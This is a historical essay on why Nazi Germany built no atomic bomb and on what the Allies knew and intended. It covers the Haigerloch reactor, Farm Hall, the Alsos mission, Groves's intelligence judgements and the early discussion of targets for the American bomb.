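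After that the German work split between two designs. At Gottow, Diebner hung small cubes of uranium in heavy water, much as Fermi was distributing lumps of uranium through graphite. This multiplied neutrons better than any earlier German arrangement. Heisenberg preferred flat plates, which were easier to treat mathematically, and his institute used them for its next two large experiments. Bombing also slowed the work. In summer 1943 the institute moved about a third of its staff from Berlin to Hechingen, in southern Germany. On 30 January 1945 Walther Gerlach, the physicist who had taken over from Esau, ordered the reactor group to leave Berlin too.

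The German physicists rebuilt their last reactor in a wine cellar cut into the rock at Haigerloch, a village near Hechingen. This time they used Diebner's uranium cubes, hanging 664 of them on 78 wires. When they pumped in 1.5 tons of heavy water, the neutron count rose, but the reaction did not sustain itself. They estimated that the reactor would have to be 50 percent larger. American troops captured Haigerloch on 23 April.

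Koeth (2019), in *The Physicists in the Basement of the High Castle*, describes the Haigerloch reactor as very close to criticality, the point where *k* reaches one, and as comparable in scale to Fermi's. Reed gives reasons to doubt this. The reactor held only about 1.5 tons of uranium, a small fraction of what Fermi used, although a heavy-water reactor needs less. In 2009 Italian engineers modelled it with modern software and got a *k* of about 0.85. At that value, each neutron from the source leads to a total of about 1/(1 − 0.85), or nearly seven, neutrons before the chain dies out. The main fault was the spacing of the uranium cubes. Neutrons need about 11 centimetres of heavy water to slow down properly, but the gaps were only 5 to 8 centimetres.

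Even if the reactor had worked, it would not have given Germany a bomb. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt of power, and the Nagasaki bomb contained about six kilograms. The first American heavy-water reactor ran at 0.3 megawatts. At that power, making six kilograms would take more than seventy years.

### The size of the German effort

Popp and colleagues estimate that the German programme cost 10 million marks, or $4 million at the 1940 exchange rate, though elsewhere in the same article they equate it to about $8 million. Either figure is less than half a percent of the Manhattan Project's cost. No reliable count of everyone involved seems to exist. A common estimate is about 70 scientists in 1942, of whom perhaps 40 spent most of their time on fission.

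| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Money | about 10 million marks ($4–8 million) | $1.89 billion by the end of 1945 |
| Staff at the peak | about 70 scientists | about 125,000 people of all kinds |
| Uranium metal | 13,700 kg produced in the whole war | 100,000 kg in one reactor at Oak Ridge |
| Heavy water | about 1,500 kg in the largest experiments | about 30,500 kg produced in 1943–45, a third of it in Canada |
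| Reactors | none self-sustaining | three of 250 megawatts at Hanford, and several smaller ones |

By the end of the war Germany had made more than the ten tons of uranium metal that Heisenberg and Döpel had asked for, but it never had nearly enough heavy water. The plant at Vemork at first produced 10 kilograms a month, so five tons would have taken forty years. Harteck's improvements eventually raised this to 180 kilograms a month, or five tons in a little over two years, but Allied raids ended production there in late 1943.

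Germany could pay for a large weapons programme when its leaders wanted one. The V-2 rocket programme cost about 2 billion marks, two hundred times as much as the uranium work. The rocket programme's managers used some 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers, and about a third of them died.

### Karlsch's claim of German tests

The German historian Rainer Karlsch argued in *Hitlers Bombe* (2005) that some scientists got much further than this. He claimed that a team under Diebner set off a small nuclear device at Ohrdruf, in Thuringia, in March 1945, killing several hundred prisoners. He also thought there had been a test on the Baltic island of Rügen the previous autumn. His evidence included witnesses' recollections and a Soviet military intelligence report from March 1945. The device he described would have used ordinary explosives to squeeze a small amount of nuclear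 fuel until some of it fused.

Most historians reject the claim. Popp and colleagues call bombs of this kind impossible because explosives alone cannot compress and heat the fuel nearly enough, and Germany had neither the enriched uranium nor the plutonium that might have helped. The Alsos mission, the Allied unit that followed the armies into Germany, found no trace of even the early stages of building a bomb. In 2006 Germany's national measurement institute reported that soil samples from Ohrdruf showed no sign of a nuclear explosion. Walker took Karlsch's documents seriously enough to write a magazine article with him in 2005, but the two men did not suggest that Germany had a weapon like the one dropped on Hiroshima.

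### The Farm Hall recordings

From July 1945 the British held ten German scientists for six months at Farm Hall, a country house near Cambridge, and listened to them through hidden microphones. All except Max von Laue had taken part in the uranium work. The transcripts stayed secret until the early 1990s. Wellerstein (2013), in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?*, warns that they are difficult evidence because only an English translation survives and the men may have suspected that someone was listening. But Heisenberg laughed at the idea when Diebner raised it in July.

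On the evening of 6 August they heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb, and at first most of those who spoke did not believe it. Heisenberg suggested that "some dilettante in America who knows very little about it" had made a false claim. He could not imagine that the Americans had obtained tons of uranium-235. Hahn objected that Heisenberg used to tell him 50 kilograms would be enough. The BBC's nine o'clock news then gave details that convinced them.

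Later that night Heisenberg explained to Hahn how he got such a large figure. He started from the 80 doublings that an explosion requires. A neutron goes about 6 centimetres between collisions and changes direction at random, so after 80 steps it has typically strayed √80 × 6, or about 54 centimetres. He concluded that the uranium had to be a ball of that radius, and he estimated its weight at about a ton, though it would weigh more than twelve.

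The reasoning is wrong because the ball does not have to hold the neutrons through all 80 generations. Many can escape, as long as each generation causes more fissions than the last. A radius of about 8 centimetres is enough for this, which gives the true critical mass of about 46 kilograms.

On 14 August Heisenberg lectured to the others on how the bomb worked. Gottstein calls his theory correct, while Walker says it was better but still gave no accurate estimate. By either account, Heisenberg was much closer after about a week than on the first night.

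### Why Germany built no bomb

Walker argues that Germany did not build a bomb because it would have taken too long and cost too much. While Germany was winning, it did not seem to need a new weapon, and once the war turned against it, the army wanted results sooner than the physicists could promise them. This fits the documents from the winter of 1941–42, which are better evidence than the scientists' statements after Hiroshima.

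The German physicists' estimate was also good. They reportedly told Speer that a bomb would take three to five years. In November 1941 the American scientific committee had guessed that an all-out effort might produce bombs in three or four years, and it took the Americans three years and nine months. The two countries had similar forecasts but made opposite decisions. The Americans had more money and industry, and no enemy was bombing their factories. They also feared that Germany was ahead of them, whereas the Germans had little fear of an Allied bomb to push them into a production programme. Wellerstein finds that the scientists at Farm Hall had sincerely thought their own work was well beyond anyone else's.

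Walker thinks the scientists worked as hard as they could with what they had. Popp and colleagues reply that the scientists did no work on plutonium or the physics of a bomb, yet published some 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays. They also think the army never made a real decision about a bomb, because nobody gave it a proper proposal. Their criticism of the scientists' effort is fair, but it does little to weaken Walker's main point. They themselves conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, and that even a few plutonium bombs would have required starting by about mid-1940, which had already passed by the time of the review.

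Others put more weight on scientific error. The best-known example is Walther Bothe's measurement, in Heidelberg in January 1941, of how readily graphite absorbed neutrons. He concluded that graphite would not work as a moderator, which left the Germans dependent on heavy water. Reed's 2020 survey treats this as a mistake. The 2026 article, which he co-wrote, calls the measurement correct, because the German graphite was less pure than the American. Either way, a reactor can use heavy water instead, and the Americans built one that did, but the Germans had trouble getting enough of it.

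Heisenberg also thought that a reactor would settle safely at about 800°C by itself, so the German designs had no proper control rods. Reed explains why he was wrong. If one of the reactors had worked, this mistake could have been very dangerous, but it is not why Germany had no bomb.

German officials did not turn down a bomb because of the mistaken idea that it would need tons of uranium-235, though such a requirement would have made it hopeless. A report to Army Ordnance in early 1942 put the critical mass at between 10 and 100 kilograms, a range that includes the correct figure, and Heisenberg's comparison to a pineapple was also close. Both were rough guesses, and Heisenberg had apparently never calculated the critical mass.

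Rivalry and poor organisation slowed the reactor work. At Farm Hall, Horst Korsching, one of the younger physicists, said that cooperation on the American scale would have been impossible in Germany because each man called the others unimportant. Gerlach shouted that this was untrue of the uranium group, according to the *Excerpt from the Declassified Transcripts of Secretly Recorded Conversations at Farm Hall*. Better management might have produced a working reactor by 1945, but it would not have produced the factories needed for a bomb.

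The most disputed explanation is that the physicists did not want to give Hitler a bomb. Robert Jungk suggested this in a bestselling book in 1956. Thomas Powers, an American journalist, argued it at length in *Heisenberg's War* (1993), claiming that Heisenberg deliberately let the project die by stressing its difficulties to officials. There is some wartime evidence of reluctance. In 1941 a refugee brought the Americans a message from Fritz Houtermans, a physicist in Berlin, that Heisenberg was trying to delay the work. Heisenberg also helped block plans to bring the captured Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany, though he may have done so to protect Niels Bohr's institute.

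Weizsäcker made the same case at Farm Hall within hours of the news, saying that the physicists had not done it because, on principle, they had not wanted to. Hahn replied that he did not believe him. Erich Bagge told Diebner that the claim was absurd, and that it might be true of Weizsäcker but not of all of them. The article *Bomb Apologetics* treats the claim as a self-serving explanation of their failure. Its timing counts against it, since it let the physicists present a defeat as a moral choice.

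Heisenberg himself claimed less. He said he was glad, at the bottom of his heart, to have been working on a reactor and not a bomb. He also said that in spring 1942 he and his colleagues would not have had the "moral courage" to tell the government to employ 120,000 men on a bomb. That number is close to the American workforce reported in the news that evening, so he was partly judging 1942 by what he had just learned. His disbelief at the news counts against Powers's argument, because a man who thinks a bomb is impracticable has no need to sabotage it. So does his answer to Milch, which was more likely to interest an air force commander than to put him off.

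Some of the physicists were probably relieved, and may have worked less hard as a result. That is far short of sabotage, which Heisenberg did not claim. When Jungk's book came out, Heisenberg wrote to him that he did not want people to think he had resisted Hitler. Jungk printed the complimentary part of the letter in the Danish edition but omitted this disclaimer.

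## What the Allies knew about the German programme, and when

In the winter of 1941–42 the German army concluded that an atomic bomb would come too late for the war. The Allies took three more years to become sure there was no German bomb. Wellerstein, writing on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, doubts that anyone can name the date they "knew", because their confidence grew gradually and some became confident long before others. British intelligence was fairly sure by the end of 1943. General Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not convinced until spring 1945.

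### Compton's warning

On 22 June 1942 Arthur Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush that the German threat was closer than he had supposed. If the Germans knew what the Americans knew, he warned, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the Americans expected to have their own.

Harold Urey, the chemist who had discovered heavy hydrogen, explained this kind of reasoning to Bush four days later. He thought it unsafe to assume that the Germans were less efficient than the Americans. He estimated that the Germans should have a plant for separating isotopes within a year, because the Americans needed two years to get one running and the Germans had started about a year earlier. Apart from the head start, he based the estimate entirely on the American programme.

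Wellerstein notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany, and Compton's memo asked for secret service work there. Compton had, however, heard a false rumour that Germany had a chain reaction going. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, traces how it reached him. A son of the German physicist Friedrich Dessauer told a friend of Leo Szilard in 1941, and Szilard told Compton on 1 June. By 15 July Compton was calling the rumour "apparently reliable information", and he guessed that the reactor had been running for two or three months.

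The fear peaked in 1942 largely because the American work was going well. In the first half of the year the Americans found that a bomb would need less uranium than they had thought, and that both routes to a bomb looked feasible. They concluded that the Germans could probably build a bomb too, but the findings didn't show whether the Germans were trying. Compton also wanted the American programme to go faster, and a German threat helped his case, though Wellerstein thinks Compton's fear was genuine. Some of the Chicago scientists expected Hitler to drop radioactive material on the city on Christmas Day 1942 and sent their families to the country.

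To get better evidence, Bush looked for unusual additions to German power stations, reasoning that a plant making bomb material would need a great deal of electricity and cooling water. He had given up by September 1942, because Germany had plenty of power and a secret plant could draw on the existing grid. In December he told Secretary of War Stimson and other senior officials that "almost no real information is available". He guessed, much as the scientists had in June, that Germany might be six months or a year ahead.

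### The British assessment

The British had been watching German physics since spring 1940. They listed the scientists a bomb project would need, obtained German journals through neutral countries, and checked which physicists were still teaching university courses. Rudolf Peierls was still looking for signs of a German bomb in February 1942, two years after his memorandum with Frisch. That month he and his colleague Klaus Fuchs reported finding no "very new indications" in the German literature, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conscience, Arrogation and the Atomic Scientists* (1994).

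The British also had a spy in Germany, Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist whose job at the scientific publisher Springer gave him a good reason to know what physicists were doing. The British could easily account for Werner Heisenberg's movements, which made it seem unlikely that he was running a secret weapons project. By contrast, many leading Allied physicists had by then disappeared from their universities to work at Los Alamos.

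Some of the evidence was worrying. The Germans had captured a large stock of uranium in Belgium and were trying to get more heavy water from Norway. But the British found nothing to connect the scientists and the materials to a large industrial effort. By the end of 1943 they had concluded that Germany had no serious bomb project, and they told the Americans.

The Federation of American Scientists essay, a personal and often polemical piece by the organisation's president, Jeremy Stone, says the British were convinced as early as summer 1943. It reports that Michael Perrin, who helped run the British atomic programme, took Groves aside that year and told him so. Groves replied, "Well, you may be right, but I don't believe you."

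Stone suggests that the British could have stopped the American project by insisting on their conclusion that summer. This seems unlikely, because the evidence was mostly that nobody had found anything, and Groves had already heard and rejected it.

### Groves's letter to Dill

In a letter of 17 January 1944 to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington, Groves agreed that a German atomic attack was unlikely and that the British evidence supported this. But he called the evidence "indirect and negative" and wrote that the Americans "cannot afford to accept it as a final conclusion". The Allies had repeated reports that Germany had enough raw material, and they knew that German scientists had taken an early interest in fission. Groves wrote that both points "must be explained away" first.

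Neither fact proved that Germany had a bomb project. Germany had the uranium but lacked the plants to turn it into a bomb, and its scientists were working towards a reactor. The Allies could dismiss the facts as evidence of a bomb project only by finding out what the scientists were doing, and in January 1944 they had no way to do that.

Groves had also just received alarming testimony from Niels Bohr, who had escaped from Denmark. In December 1943 Bohr told Major Robert Furman, who ran Groves's foreign intelligence, about a visit from Heisenberg in 1941. After the war Bohr wrote that Heisenberg had given him the firm impression that Germany was doing everything it could to develop atomic weapons. If Bohr said the same to Furman, as Houghton thinks likely, Groves had a Nobel laureate's word against the British assessment. However, Bohr's conversation with Heisenberg was two years old and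 predated the German army's review.

Some Americans also read both German publications and the lack of news about German uranium work as signs of danger, so it is hard to see what Germany could have done to reassure them. German physicists were still publishing on fission and isotope separation after American physicists had stopped. This suggested that the German government did not think the subjects important, but the Americans suspected a trick. They also knew a good deal about German rockets, because people on the ground could watch the test flights, and hardly anything about the uranium work. Some took this to mean that Germany was guarding the uranium work more closely.

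### Proving that there is no project

Failing to find a project doesn't prove that there isn't one, but it can be good evidence if the search would probably have found one that existed.

Suppose an official starts by thinking that there is a chance *p* that Germany has a serious bomb project, and that intelligence would miss such a project with probability *m*. The search finds nothing. If there are no false alarms, the chance of a project is now

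*p* × *m* / (*p* × *m* + 1 − *p*).

For example, if *p* is one half and the search would miss half of all such projects, finding nothing lowers the chance only to one in three. If the search would miss only one in twenty, the chance falls to about 5 percent. It reaches zero only if the search could not have missed anything, and no real search is that reliable.

Groves could agree with the British about the odds and still disagree about what to do. The Allies might lose London if they wrongly concluded that there was no German bomb, whereas they would waste money and labour if they wrongly concluded that there was one. At a 5 percent chance of a German bomb, the $939 million that the Manhattan Project spent in 1944 was worth paying if saving London was worth more than about $19 billion, assuming that the money would save it.

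The same reasoning, with the same weakness, had justified starting the project. It works almost as well if the chance of a German bomb is only 1 percent, and nobody could say in 1944 whether the chance was 1 percent or one in ten thousand. Wellerstein makes a similar point about Groves, for whom a German bomb was so unacceptable, even very late in the war, that the mere possibility of one could justify nearly anything.

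### What the size of the American plants implied

The size of the American plants in Tennessee and Washington State was the best reason to think that the search would have found a German project. In 1941 the MAUD Committee had expected to make bombs in a plant costing £5 million, which Germany could have afforded and might have hidden. By 1944 the Americans had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on plants that were visible from miles away. If a German bomb needed anything similar, Germany would have had great difficulty building the plants under Allied bombing, and Allied intelligence was unlikely to miss them. A reader of the Nuclear Secrecy Blog made this argument in a comment, and Wellerstein agreed. In his view, it eventually would have taken miracles for the Germans to have a bomb in time.

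The counterargument was that the Germans might have found an easier way to separate uranium. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos, told Furman that the Germans might be able to do it in a kitchen sink. He was exaggerating, but the science was new, and the Americans had not found every method. During the war they never got gas centrifuges, later the standard method of enrichment, to work on a useful scale.

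Groves worried more about plutonium. He expected the Germans to ignore safety and make Jewish prisoners work in dangerous radiation, which would save them time, equipment and materials. For a single bomb, they would not have needed anything as big as Hanford, where each reactor ran at 250 megawatts. A reactor makes about three-quarters of a gram of plutonium a day for each megawatt, so a 22-megawatt reactor would make the six kilograms for one bomb in a year. Intelligence officers could easily have overlooked the building for a reactor that small.

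But a reactor that size would still have needed a lot of cooling water, which can carry traces of radioactivity after passing through a reactor. Oppenheimer had suggested in 1943 that agents test rivers downstream of suspicious plants, and the Allies later did so. Major Horace Calvert, whom Groves sent to London in January 1944, had analysts estimate the output of the Czech uranium mine from aerial photographs of its ore piles. His office also listed the metal refineries, physics laboratories, pump makers and power plants in Axis territory and checked them one by one. It eventually found recent addresses for most of the German scientists it was looking for. These independent checks made the Allies much less likely to miss a project than they had been in 1942, when Bush looked at power stations.

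### Stimson's two briefings

American officials became less worried about a German bomb during 1944. In February Stimson briefed a few members of Congress on the American project and told them that the United States was "probably in a race with the enemy". In June he told some of the same men that "in the early part of this effort" the Americans "had been in a serious race with Germany" and had felt that Germany was probably ahead at the start. Bush added that since the heavy bombing of German industry, the Americans were "probably now well ahead of them".

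Bush's notes are the only surviving evidence here of these meetings, so the exact tenses may be his. But Stimson needed these men to keep funding the project, and citing a current German threat would have helped him persuade them. The fact that he described the race as past is therefore good evidence that he was less worried.

He did not claim there was no German project, and the army was still taking precautions. Some American officers carried Geiger counters ashore in Normandy that same month, and army doctors had instructions to watch for radiation sickness in case the Germans spread radioactive material on the beaches. These measures took little effort, so they made sense even against a danger that hardly anyone expected.

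### The Alsos mission

Lieutenant Colonel John Lansdale, Groves's head of security, decided in 1943 that the Allies could get reliable answers only by sending people into captured laboratories. His decision led to the Alsos mission, a small group of soldiers and scientists under Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash. Its official subject was all German military science, which hid the Allies' special interest in atomic research. Groves was horrified to learn that *alsos* is Greek for "grove", but he kept the name because changing it would have drawn attention to it.

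The mission reached Italy in December 1943, but the two physicists it most wanted, Edoardo Amaldi and Gian Carlo Wick, were in Rome, and the Allied advance had stalled well to the south. When the Americans reached the two men after Rome fell in June 1944, both denied having done any atomic work for Germany. They thought a German bomb would take at least ten years, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014).

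In August the mission entered Paris and questioned Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory German physicists had used during the occupation. He said the Germans had "made little progress" and named several of his visitors, including Kurt Diebner and Walther Bothe. Some of his questioners did not entirely trust him, but he agreed with the Italians, who had worked separately from him, and with the British.

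The best evidence came from Strasbourg in November 1944. Several leading scientists whom Germany had placed at the university there refused to talk, but Samuel Goudsmit, the Dutch-born physicist who led the mission's scientific work, found a large collection of papers, including Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker's files. According to HistoryNet, he and a colleague concluded from the papers that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to have one in any reasonable time. It had started on a reactor but had not achieved a chain reaction. They also concluded that it had not begun to separate uranium-235, though Paul Harteck had in fact run small separation experiments.

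Before the Strasbourg papers, the Allies had mostly had an absence of evidence. The papers described the actual programme. They included letters to and from Heisenberg, whom the Allies considered the one man indispensable to any German project, and the writers had not expected an enemy to read them. The remaining possibility was that Germany had a second, better project that Weizsäcker and Heisenberg knew nothing about. Goudsmit was not certain until he had checked further.

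In December 1944 an American agent, the former baseball player Moe Berg, took a pistol to a lecture Heisenberg gave in Zurich, with orders to shoot him if he seemed close to a bomb. Berg did not think he was. A month after the discoveries at Strasbourg, someone in Washington evidently still considered the danger serious enough to justify an assassination.

The mission entered Germany in February 1945. Over the next three months it captured the laboratories, the reactor at Haigerloch and most of the leading scientists. By this time the mission was also trying to keep German scientists and uranium away from the Soviet Union. In March, at Groves's request, 612 bombers destroyed a uranium works near Berlin that lay in the planned Soviet zone. The scale of these operations is therefore not good evidence of how much the Americans still feared a German bomb.

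### Groves's standard of proof

Groves later wrote that "unless and until we had positive knowledge to the contrary", the Americans had to assume that Germany's best scientists had the full support of its government and industry. Stone presents this assumption as Groves's response to the Strasbourg papers. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History instead describes it as the starting point of the intelligence effort, which makes more sense.

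The rule was prudent in 1943, because the Allies had barely begun to investigate and several of the people telling them not to worry had little direct knowledge. A later American error also supports it. After the war, American intelligence expected a Soviet bomb in 1953 at the earliest, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Houghton found that analysts had relied on speculation and on the American and German experiences, with hardly any information from inside the Soviet Union. If Groves had dismissed Germany in 1943 on the same kind of reasoning, he would have been right partly by luck.

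By the end of 1944 the rule was harder to defend as a guide to what to believe. Groves declared himself satisfied before Germany surrendered, but only after the Allies had captured the uranium. In April 1945 Lansdale's team found about 1,100 tons of uranium ore near Stassfurt, most of the roughly 1,200 tons that Germany had taken from Belgium in 1940. Groves told General Marshall, the army's chief of staff, that this "would seem to remove definitely any possibility" of a German atomic bomb in the war.

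The evidence that satisfied Groves in April 1945 did not strictly prove that Germany could not build a bomb. Even if only half of the missing hundred tons was uranium, it contained more than 300 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for several bombs, and Germany still had the Czech mines. The missing ore was harmless only because Germany had no plant to separate the uranium-235. The British had inferred this at the end of 1943, but Groves would not accept it as final then, although the evidence he accepted in 1945 also left some doubt.

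He asked for much less evidence about Japan. In a passage of his memoirs reproduced in Isegoria's *120 kilograms of heavy water were being delivered to the Nazis* (2025), he wrote that the Americans made no appreciable effort to find out about Japanese atomic work. He saw "not even the remotest possibility" that Japan had enough uranium and thought its industry was too weak, and American physicists who knew their Japanese colleagues thought there were too few good ones. These were reasonable grounds, and Germany deserved a much closer look because it had more uranium, more physicists and a known interest in fission. But he ruled Japan out on industrial capacity and expert opinion alone, while for Germany he wanted explanations even after the British had searched.

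From September 1943, Groves was responsible for both building the American bomb and judging how close Germany was to having one. News that the German threat was over would have weakened the main public reason for his project. A cautious officer with no stake in the bomb might have written the same letter to Dill, so we need not assume that Groves was dishonest. But nobody with equal authority and less interest in the answer was checking his judgement.

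After Strasbourg, the Allies could fairly conclude from the available evidence that Germany was very unlikely to build an atomic bomb during the war. They no longer had good reason to treat the question as open, though they were right to keep checking.

### Who was told

Very few people saw this evidence. Bush's report of December 1942 went to Stimson, Marshall and Vice President Henry Wallace. Later reports went mainly to Groves, who decided who else needed them. He kept the State Department out as far as he could and gave the American ambassador in London a misleading account of Calvert's job. Of the four scientists on the first Alsos team, only James Fisk knew its main purpose. Goudsmit, the scientist who learned most about the German programme, got his post partly because he had never worked on the American bomb and so could reveal nothing about it if the Germans caught him.

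Under a policy Groves called compartmentalisation, each scientist on the project learned only what his own work required, so someone designing a detonator would not officially be told about Heisenberg. The policy protected secrets and, Groves thought, kept people from wasting time on other people's problems. Officials at the Chicago laboratory refused to let more than three people at a time discuss subjects such as international control of the bomb, and Oppenheimer agreed with Groves to keep the Los Alamos seminars to scientific matters. Scientists who heard something about Germany therefore had little chance to discuss what it meant.

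Stone argues that neither government wanted to tell the scientists, because both wanted the bomb for its own sake. The Federation of American Scientists essay offers little direct evidence of this motive, and Groves's ordinary secrecy rules would have kept most of the scientists uninformed in any case. But Groves made exceptions when he needed help. Philip Morrison, a Los Alamos physicist, went to Washington to analyse German river water, and a reader of Wellerstein's article remembered him saying he had concluded from the analysis that Germany had no bomb project.

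Despite the secrecy, scientists at Los Alamos seem to have realised by the end of 1944 that Germany would not be the target. Joseph Rotblat, by his own account, left for that reason. The others had no official statement and had to work it out from rumours, the war news and their own knowledge of what it took to build a bomb.

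## What the American government wanted the bomb for

Joseph Rotblat worked on the bomb to deter Germany and left when he thought there was nothing to deter. It is much less clear that the American government ever shared his purpose. President Roosevelt's purpose mattered most, but he kept no diary, seldom explained himself, and died in April 1945 without telling his successor, Harry Truman, what he meant to do with the bomb. Most of the evidence about his intentions comes from notes other people made after meetings.

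The main American policy papers of 1942 to 1944 contain no plan for telling Germany about the bomb, which a government that wanted it only as a deterrent would have needed. Such a government would also have intended to use the bomb only if Germany used one first, but from 1943 American officials were discussing using it against Japan, which they did not suspect of having one.

### Early statements of purpose

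In October 1939 the economist Alexander Sachs told Roosevelt what was in Einstein's letter. Sachs later recalled that Roosevelt summed up the aim as making sure the Nazis "don't blow us up". Roosevelt may have been thinking of deterrence, but he could equally have meant watching German research or getting a bomb first. At the time he set up only a committee to look into uranium.

By March 1942 Vannevar Bush was giving Roosevelt two reasons to go on. Makhijani (1995), in *“Always” the target?*, quotes Bush's report that the successful use of atomic bombs "might be determining in the war effort", and that it would be exceedingly serious if the enemy succeeded first. The first reason did not depend on a German bomb project. In June Bush and his closest colleague on the project, the chemist James Conant, sent Roosevelt a report, and on the strength of it he approved production plants. They described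 the plants in detail and predicted a bomb equal to several thousand tons of TNT by early 1944, but did not say whether the United States would drop it, use it as a threat or demonstrate it.

### The Truk discussion

The Military Policy Committee held the first recorded discussion of a target on 5 May 1943. The committee had overseen the project since September 1942, and its job included planning how to use the bomb. Bush, Conant, Groves, Rear Admiral William Purnell and Major General Wilhelm Styer attended the meeting. They spent most of it on plant schedules, heavy water and staffing, and discussed the target at the end.

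According to Groves's minutes, the general view "appeared to be" that the best target for the first bomb was the Japanese fleet concentrated at Truk, a naval base in the Caroline Islands. Styer suggested Tokyo. Others answered that if the bomb failed to explode, it should land in water too deep for easy salvage. Those at the meeting chose the Japanese as the target because they "would not be so apt to secure knowledge from it" as the Germans.

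The committee was choosing where to drop a bomb on a country with no atomic weapons, and the minutes contain no suggestion of waiting for an enemy to use one first, so it was not planning a deterrent. But the members still feared a German bomb. They thought a dud would be dangerous in German hands because they believed Germany had a project whose scientists could learn from it.

Makhijani suggests that "a form of nuclear deterrence was at work", with the Americans as the side deterred. This stretches the term, because the committee's recorded worry was that an unexploded bomb might be salvaged, and Groves noted nothing about German retaliation. That worry also applied only to a bomb that might fail, so the minutes contain no reason to spare Germany a second bomb if the first had worked at Truk.

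### Summer 1943

On 24 June, seven weeks after the Truk discussion, Bush talked to Roosevelt and wrote an account for Conant. He had told Roosevelt that a bomb might be ready in early January 1945, and that the Americans did not really know how the Germans were doing. Roosevelt wondered how the enemy would behave if they expected to get a bomb, and whether they would stay on the defensive until they had it. The two men then briefly discussed using the American bomb on Japan or the Japanese fleet. Bush tried to explain that "our point of view or our emphasis on the program would shift" if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany, but he did not think he had got the idea across.

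Bush didn't record what would shift. He may have meant the urgency, since the Americans were not racing Japan to a bomb. He had been at the May meeting and still spoke of Japan as a possibility that would change the project, so he cannot have thought the committee had settled the matter. He also contrasted *using* the bomb against Japan with *using* it against Germany, and did not include deterring Germany in the comparison.

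Two weeks later Conant suggested to Bush that the United States might use the bomb in retaliation if the Germans attacked Allied troops with radioactive poisons. Malloy (2007), in *‘The Rules of Civilized Warfare’*, reports that this is the only contemporaneous mention he has found of possible use against Germany after May 1943.

In its report of 21 August 1943, the Military Policy Committee expected an American bomb between autumn 1944 and the start of 1945, but warned that the Germans might have one first if the war went on unduly long. The United States might then have to "stand the first punishing blows" before it could destroy the enemy. Of all the papers from this period, this report comes closest to the deterrence rationale, because it connects the American bomb with a German atomic attack. But the committee was describing a war in which Germany had not been deterred, and the Allies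 survived a German strike before winning. The committee did not propose telling Germany anything beforehand.

Two days earlier, Roosevelt and Churchill had signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), which pooled the two countries' work and called it "vital to our common safety in the present War". Those words fit a fear of a German bomb. The two leaders also promised not to use the weapon against anyone else, or pass information about it to others, without each other's consent. They were therefore allowing for its use and keeping it secret from the country they might have wanted to deter.

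### Hyde Park, September 1944

Roosevelt and Churchill returned to the subject at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park, New York, a few weeks after the liberation of Paris. Their short record of the conversation is dated 18 September 1944, though a British official noted in the margin that it was really the 19th. They agreed that when a bomb was available "it might perhaps, after mature consideration, be used against the Japanese". They also agreed that the Japanese should then be warned that the bombardment would be repeated until they surrendered. They did not mention Germany. The threat was meant to make Japan surrender, not to deter it from anything.

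"Might perhaps" is weak language for a decision, and few people could have acted on it. After Roosevelt's death the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, and Stimson had to ask the British for one. The American government's published text, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, is a photograph that Churchill supplied in summer 1945. The document is good evidence of what the two leaders were considering that September, but it did not guide the people who planned the attack.

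The leaders also rejected Niels Bohr's proposal to tell the world about the bomb. In the version printed as *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), they also ordered enquiries into his activities. On 22 September Roosevelt discussed Bohr with Bush and Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, understood Bohr's ideas to include immediate disclosure and the bomb's "use as a threat against Germany". If Bush understood him correctly, both leaders had heard a version of the deterrence rationale and rejected the disclosure it required. But Bush was reporting Bohr's views at second hand, and Bohr's own memorandum to Roosevelt that July was mainly about reaching an understanding with the Soviet Union before the bomb was finished.

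In a further note to Conant, Bush recorded that Roosevelt had asked whether the United States should use the bomb on the Japanese, or only test it at home and threaten them with it. Bush replied that they did not need to settle this for some time. Roosevelt does not seem to have pursued the question, but the exchange is an exception to the claim in Malloy (2009), *Four Days in May*, that there is no evidence that high-level American authorities ever considered whether to use the bomb.

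### Roosevelt's question about Germany

Time's *The Bomb That Didn't Drop* reported Groves as saying that Roosevelt was "perfectly prepared" to order the bomb's use on Germany. On 30 December 1944, during the Battle of the Bulge, Groves and Stimson went to the White House to report on the project. Groves wrote in his 1962 memoirs that Roosevelt wanted him to be ready to drop the first bombs on Germany if the war in Europe was still going on.

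Neither man's notes from the time support this. Stimson's diary describes a fifteen-minute meeting, mostly about diplomacy, and Groves's record does not mention targets. A video by the Deutsches Historisches Museum, Germany's national history museum, also starts its discussion of an atomic attack on Germany from two statements by Groves. Groves also had a reason to tell the story. Time presented it as an answer to the charge that the United States bombed the Japanese because they were not white. Paul Tibbets, who commanded the bomber unit, gave the story some support when he said in old age that his first orders, in 1944, were to prepare for simultaneous attacks in Europe and the Pacific.

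Groves's story is still believable. A German offensive had just badly shocked Roosevelt, and it would have been strange for him not to ask. Groves also said that he had argued against the idea and that nobody had ever made definite plans for it, so his claim was modest. If Roosevelt did ask, Japan was not the only target he would consider. But the story does not support the deterrence rationale, because he would have been asking about an atomic attack on a country that, according to the papers found at Strasbourg a month earlier, had no atomic bomb.

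### Why Germany dropped out as a target

The main reason was timing. The report Groves gave Roosevelt on 30 December 1944 predicted that a bomb would be ready in early August 1945, and Groves was sure the war in Europe would be over by then.

He gave other reasons in an interview in the early 1960s. The Germans had strong air defences and would take any risk to shoot down and examine an unfamiliar aircraft. The Americans had no B-29 bombers in Europe. He thought a small squadron would have attracted attention and been lost, and moving a large force there would have been a huge job. Japanese buildings were also easier to damage. These reasons are sensible, but they're rather complete for an answer he supposedly gave Roosevelt on the spot in a fifteen-minute meeting, so he may have added some of them later.

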